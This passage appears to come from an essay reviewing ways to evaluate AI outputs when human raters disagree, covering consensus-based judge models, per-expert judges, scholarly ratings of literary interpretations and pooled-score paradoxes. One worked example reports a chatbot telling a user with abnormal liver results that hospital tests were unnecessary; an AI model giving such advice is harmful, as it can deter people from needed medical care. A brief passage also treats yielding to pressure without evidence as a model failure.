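which is ½ (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible result. But for the whole population, both the true share and the predicted share are 50%, so the distance is 0. A model could therefore match a country's opinions perfectly while misrepresenting everyone it had information about.

*GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out another drawback of keeping the shares. A spread of ratings may reflect raters' mistakes as well as their different tastes, and a judge model trained to reproduce the spread will reproduce both. The model will also never learn to give a reasonable verdict that no rater chose.

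Lin and colleagues therefore treat agreement and disagreement between raters differently. Their system, GrowLoop, evaluates how human-like a chatbot's replies are. Three experts rate each reply as fatal (0), poor (1) or good (2). If all three give the same rating, the reply is in the consensus zone, and a judge model has to give that rating too. Otherwise, the reply is in the divergence zone, and the judge model only has to give a rating that a reasonable person could defend.

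Of 712 replies in the test set, 364 (51.1%) fell in the consensus zone. The disagreements are understandable. In one conversation, a user who had argued with her long-distance boyfriend said she was going to sleep. The chatbot told her to go ahead and not think about it too much, and said things would sort themselves out. One expert thought this was too brief to be comforting, while another thought it was right to leave her alone.

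The judge model used a rubric that other language models had written and revised to fit 200 replies on which the experts agreed. It matched the experts' ratings on 86% of those replies. A more informative test used new conversations, where the judge had to predict which of two replies the experts had rated higher, or whether they had tied. It was right for 78% of 355 pairs, compared with 58% for the best of nine other methods. When a tie earned half credit, the scores were 87% and 85%. Much of the advantage therefore came from recognizing ties.

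In one of these conversations, a cook with the heat off asked a voice assistant when to add the Sichuan peppercorns. The experts preferred a one-sentence answer, but all nine other methods chose a longer one or called it a tie. None of the experts had written down that people need short answers while cooking, but GrowLoop's rubric had a length criterion that covered this. This shows that people can sometimes write down an unspoken standard by comparing enough examples.

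These tests cover only the consensus zone. For the 348 replies in the divergence zone, Lin and colleagues offer two worked examples and their own opinion that the judge model's ratings were reasonable. Their case would be stronger if other experts who didn't know where the ratings came from had found the judge model's reasons as defensible as a human rater's.

One of the two examples also raises doubts about relying on consensus. A user with raised liver enzymes and uric acid asked whether to go to the hospital for more tests. The chatbot said this wasn't necessary yet, recommended healthier habits and another test in a month or two, and warned against having many tests. Two experts rated the reply good and one rated it poor. The judge model rated it fatal because the chatbot had in effect made a diagnosis and discouraged the user from seeing a doctor.

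Lin and colleagues count this as a success for the judge model, which flagged a danger the experts had missed. But if the third expert had also rated the reply good, the reply would have fallen in the consensus zone, and the same verdict would have counted as an error. The experts were judging how human the reply sounded, so their agreement would be no evidence that the medical advice was safe, which is a question for a doctor.

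Three raters are also too few to establish a consensus, so the consensus zone could include many replies that a sizable minority of experts would object to.

### A judge model for each expert

Another approach is to model each expert separately. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, collected 3,109 scores from experts for 307 product ideas that language models had generated from patents. The experts had technical or business experience in the relevant field and scored the ideas on six dimensions, including innovativeness and market size.

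The experts used the same rubric but often agreed no more than chance would produce. Among those judging ideas about language technology, agreement on a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa was −0.23 for whether customers needed the product, but 0.48 for market size. Hirota and colleagues report that experts agreed more about which ideas were in the better half, but that result comes from a measure that doesn't correct for chance. Two people who each picked half the ideas at random would score about 0.33 on it, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly.

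They then tested judge models that learned from up to nine scored examples. A personalized judge saw examples scored by the expert whose scores it had to predict, while an aggregate judge saw examples scored by other experts. The personalized judges' scores were usually closer to the expert's. In one case, an expert gave a 2 out of 5 for innovativeness to a system that would adapt electronic medical records to each user's role. The personalized judge also gave it a 2, describing it as a known use of the technology, while the aggregate judge gave it a 4. Both judges described the idea as an extension of existing technology, but they applied different standards for what counted as new.

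Some of the personalized judges' advantage could come from learning how strict an expert is. Strictness doesn't affect how an expert ranks the ideas, so Hirota and colleagues partly rule this out by checking how much of the expert's top half each judge also picked. For technical validity, the personalized judges picked 62% of the expert's top half and the aggregate judges 46%, with about 50% expected by chance. But for innovativeness, the aggregate judges did better, with 68% against 56%. The experts' standards may be more alike for innovativeness than for the other dimensions.

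A personalized judge can help an investor who wants to know which of 500 ideas a particular colleague would like. It doesn't show that the colleague is right, and it will copy the colleague's blind spots. A company can sometimes get better evidence about a business idea later, by building the product and seeing whether anyone buys it, but there is no equally direct test for a poem. If one expert's favorites consistently sold better than another's, the company would have a reason to prefer that expert's judgment.

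### Agreeing about the support for a reading

Readers who disagree about what a text means may still agree about how well someone has argued for a reading. *From annotation to reasoning* (Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen, 2026) proposes basing evaluation on this. Literary scholars would make three separate judgments of a model's interpretation: whether it contains errors, such as invented evidence; how well accurate evidence and relevant context support it; and how plausible they find it.

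Their example comes from "The Supper at Elsinore", a story by the Danish writer Karen Blixen. Madam Bæk, an elderly woman, reaches Copenhagen after a hard winter journey. The narrator compares her arrival to entering the "new Jerusalem", the heavenly city in the Book of Revelation, but then describes ordinary streets without the gold and precious stones. What does the comparison add to the portrait of Madam Bæk?

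On one reading, the passage alludes to her failing health and suggests that she is close to death. On another, it is gently comic because it imagines her inspecting heaven as practically as she inspects Copenhagen. Hershcovich and colleagues say that either reading has to account for how she accepts the city and why the narrator, rather than she, makes the comparison. They add that the passage can be both funny and about death, so scholars should rate the two readings separately rather than divide 100% between them.

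Suppose a model generates an argument for the reading about death. A claim that the new Jerusalem comes from Genesis, or that Blixen's Copenhagen has streets of gold, would be an error that any scholar could check. If the argument includes the passages about Madam Bæk's health but leaves out the narrator's tone, its support is incomplete. A scholar who thinks the passage is mainly comic could still rate the support highly if the argument dealt with the tone well, but give the reading a low rating for plausibility. A colleague might rate both highly.

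The model's developer would learn more from these ratings than from an average. Eco thought that readers could recognize bad interpretations without agreeing on the best one. Hershcovich and colleagues hope that readers can also agree on how well someone has argued for an interpretation they reject.

They have not yet tested this. They say the distinction is familiar in literary practice, but that establishing its reliability for evaluating models "requires empirical testing". The way philosophy teachers mark essays gives some reason to hope it is reliable. But Leibo and colleagues cite research suggesting that most people are bad at evaluating evidence impartially and tend to look for support for what they already believe. Scholars might therefore find the arguments for their own reading stronger without noticing why.

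Researchers could test this by asking scholars which reading of the Blixen passage they prefer, then having them rate essays arguing for each reading, including versions with the best evidence removed. If the proposal works, scholars from both camps should notice the missing evidence and agree more about how well each essay supports its reading than about how plausible the reading is. If each camp simply rates its own side higher, separating the two questions will have achieved little.

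Hershcovich and colleagues also want scholars to challenge a model and judge how it responds, which would make the evaluation iterative. A model should change its reading if a scholar points to a sentence it has overlooked, but not just because the scholar insists, since giving up a well-supported reading under pressure is also a failure. To test whether a model is responding to evidence or to pressure, the scholar could challenge the same reading once with evidence and once without.

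The choice of scholars matters too. Hershcovich and colleagues accept Fish's point that interpretive communities shape professional judgment, and add that a community's conventions can exclude people. They would document each scholar's expertise and let people challenge the criteria as well as the model's answers. A reader from outside the profession could then object to how the scholars weigh evidence, but would have to show what the scholars had missed.

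### Comparing systems and paying for judgment

These proposals produce different kinds of results:

| Proposal | What people or models judge | Who judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three principles (Kommers and colleagues) | Exchanges between people and a model | People in the relevant setting | An account of how and why a response suits its context |
| Thick evaluation (Qadri and colleagues) | Images of a culture | People from that culture | Comments on several dimensions |
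| Appropriateness (Leibo and colleagues) | Behavior in a role and setting | The community concerned | Approval or disapproval |
| Matching shares (Wu and Bodhwani) | How often a model gives each answer | A stated population | Distance from people's shares |
| Consensus and divergence (Lin and colleagues) | Replies in a conversation | Three experts, then a judge model | A fixed rating where experts agree, a defensible one elsewhere |
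| Personalized judges (Hirota and colleagues) | Business ideas | A judge model for each expert | A separate score for each expert |
| Separate judgments (Hershcovich and colleagues) | Interpretations of a text | Literary scholars | Ratings of errors, support and plausibility |

When a developer uses a single pooled score to choose between two systems, the result can depend on who took part. Suppose 70% of curators prefer system A's museum labels, while 60% of schoolteachers prefer system B's. If 100 curators and 50 teachers vote, system A wins with 60%. If each group's preferences stay the same but 50 curators and 150 teachers vote, system A loses with 47.5%.

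Separate results for each group are often enough for a decision. A museum can use the curators' results, and a school can use the teachers'. If both groups preferred system A, the developer could call it better for both without deciding how much each group should count. Errors are easier to compare because a wrong date is wrong for both groups, though they may disagree about how much it matters.

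Separate results also have limits. Estimates become less certain as groups get smaller, so a score for a handful of curators in Denmark would mean very little. Hershcovich and colleagues also warn that translating a question or a rating scale can change what it measures. A 4 from Danish scholars may not mean the same as a 4 from Brazilian scholars, so they would keep the two sets of ratings apart until someone had shown they were comparable.

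These methods take time. The South Asian workshops used about 150 hours of participants' time, not counting preparation and analysis. GrowLoop needed three ratings for each of 912 replies, or 2,736 in all, before the judge model could work alone, and it needs new ratings when replies fail in a way the rubric doesn't cover. Qadri and colleagues concede that thick evaluation is hard to scale. Hershcovich and colleagues expect a model to learn more from comments on particular steps of an argument than from a preference for one whole essay, but they expect the comments to cost more and propose testing whether the improvement is worth it.

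Evaluators can save money by having experts judge only what cheaper checks can't. An assistant with library access can confirm quotations and dates, so that a Blixen scholar reads only the essays that pass. Models could do more of the judging, but Hershcovich and colleagues first want evidence that these models agree with people for good reasons, since two models may agree only because they share preferences. The researchers also cite a study of summaries of nineteenth-century Scandinavian novels in which automated assessment was less reliable on factual accuracy and setting. For a little-known novel, even finding errors may therefore require someone who has read the book.
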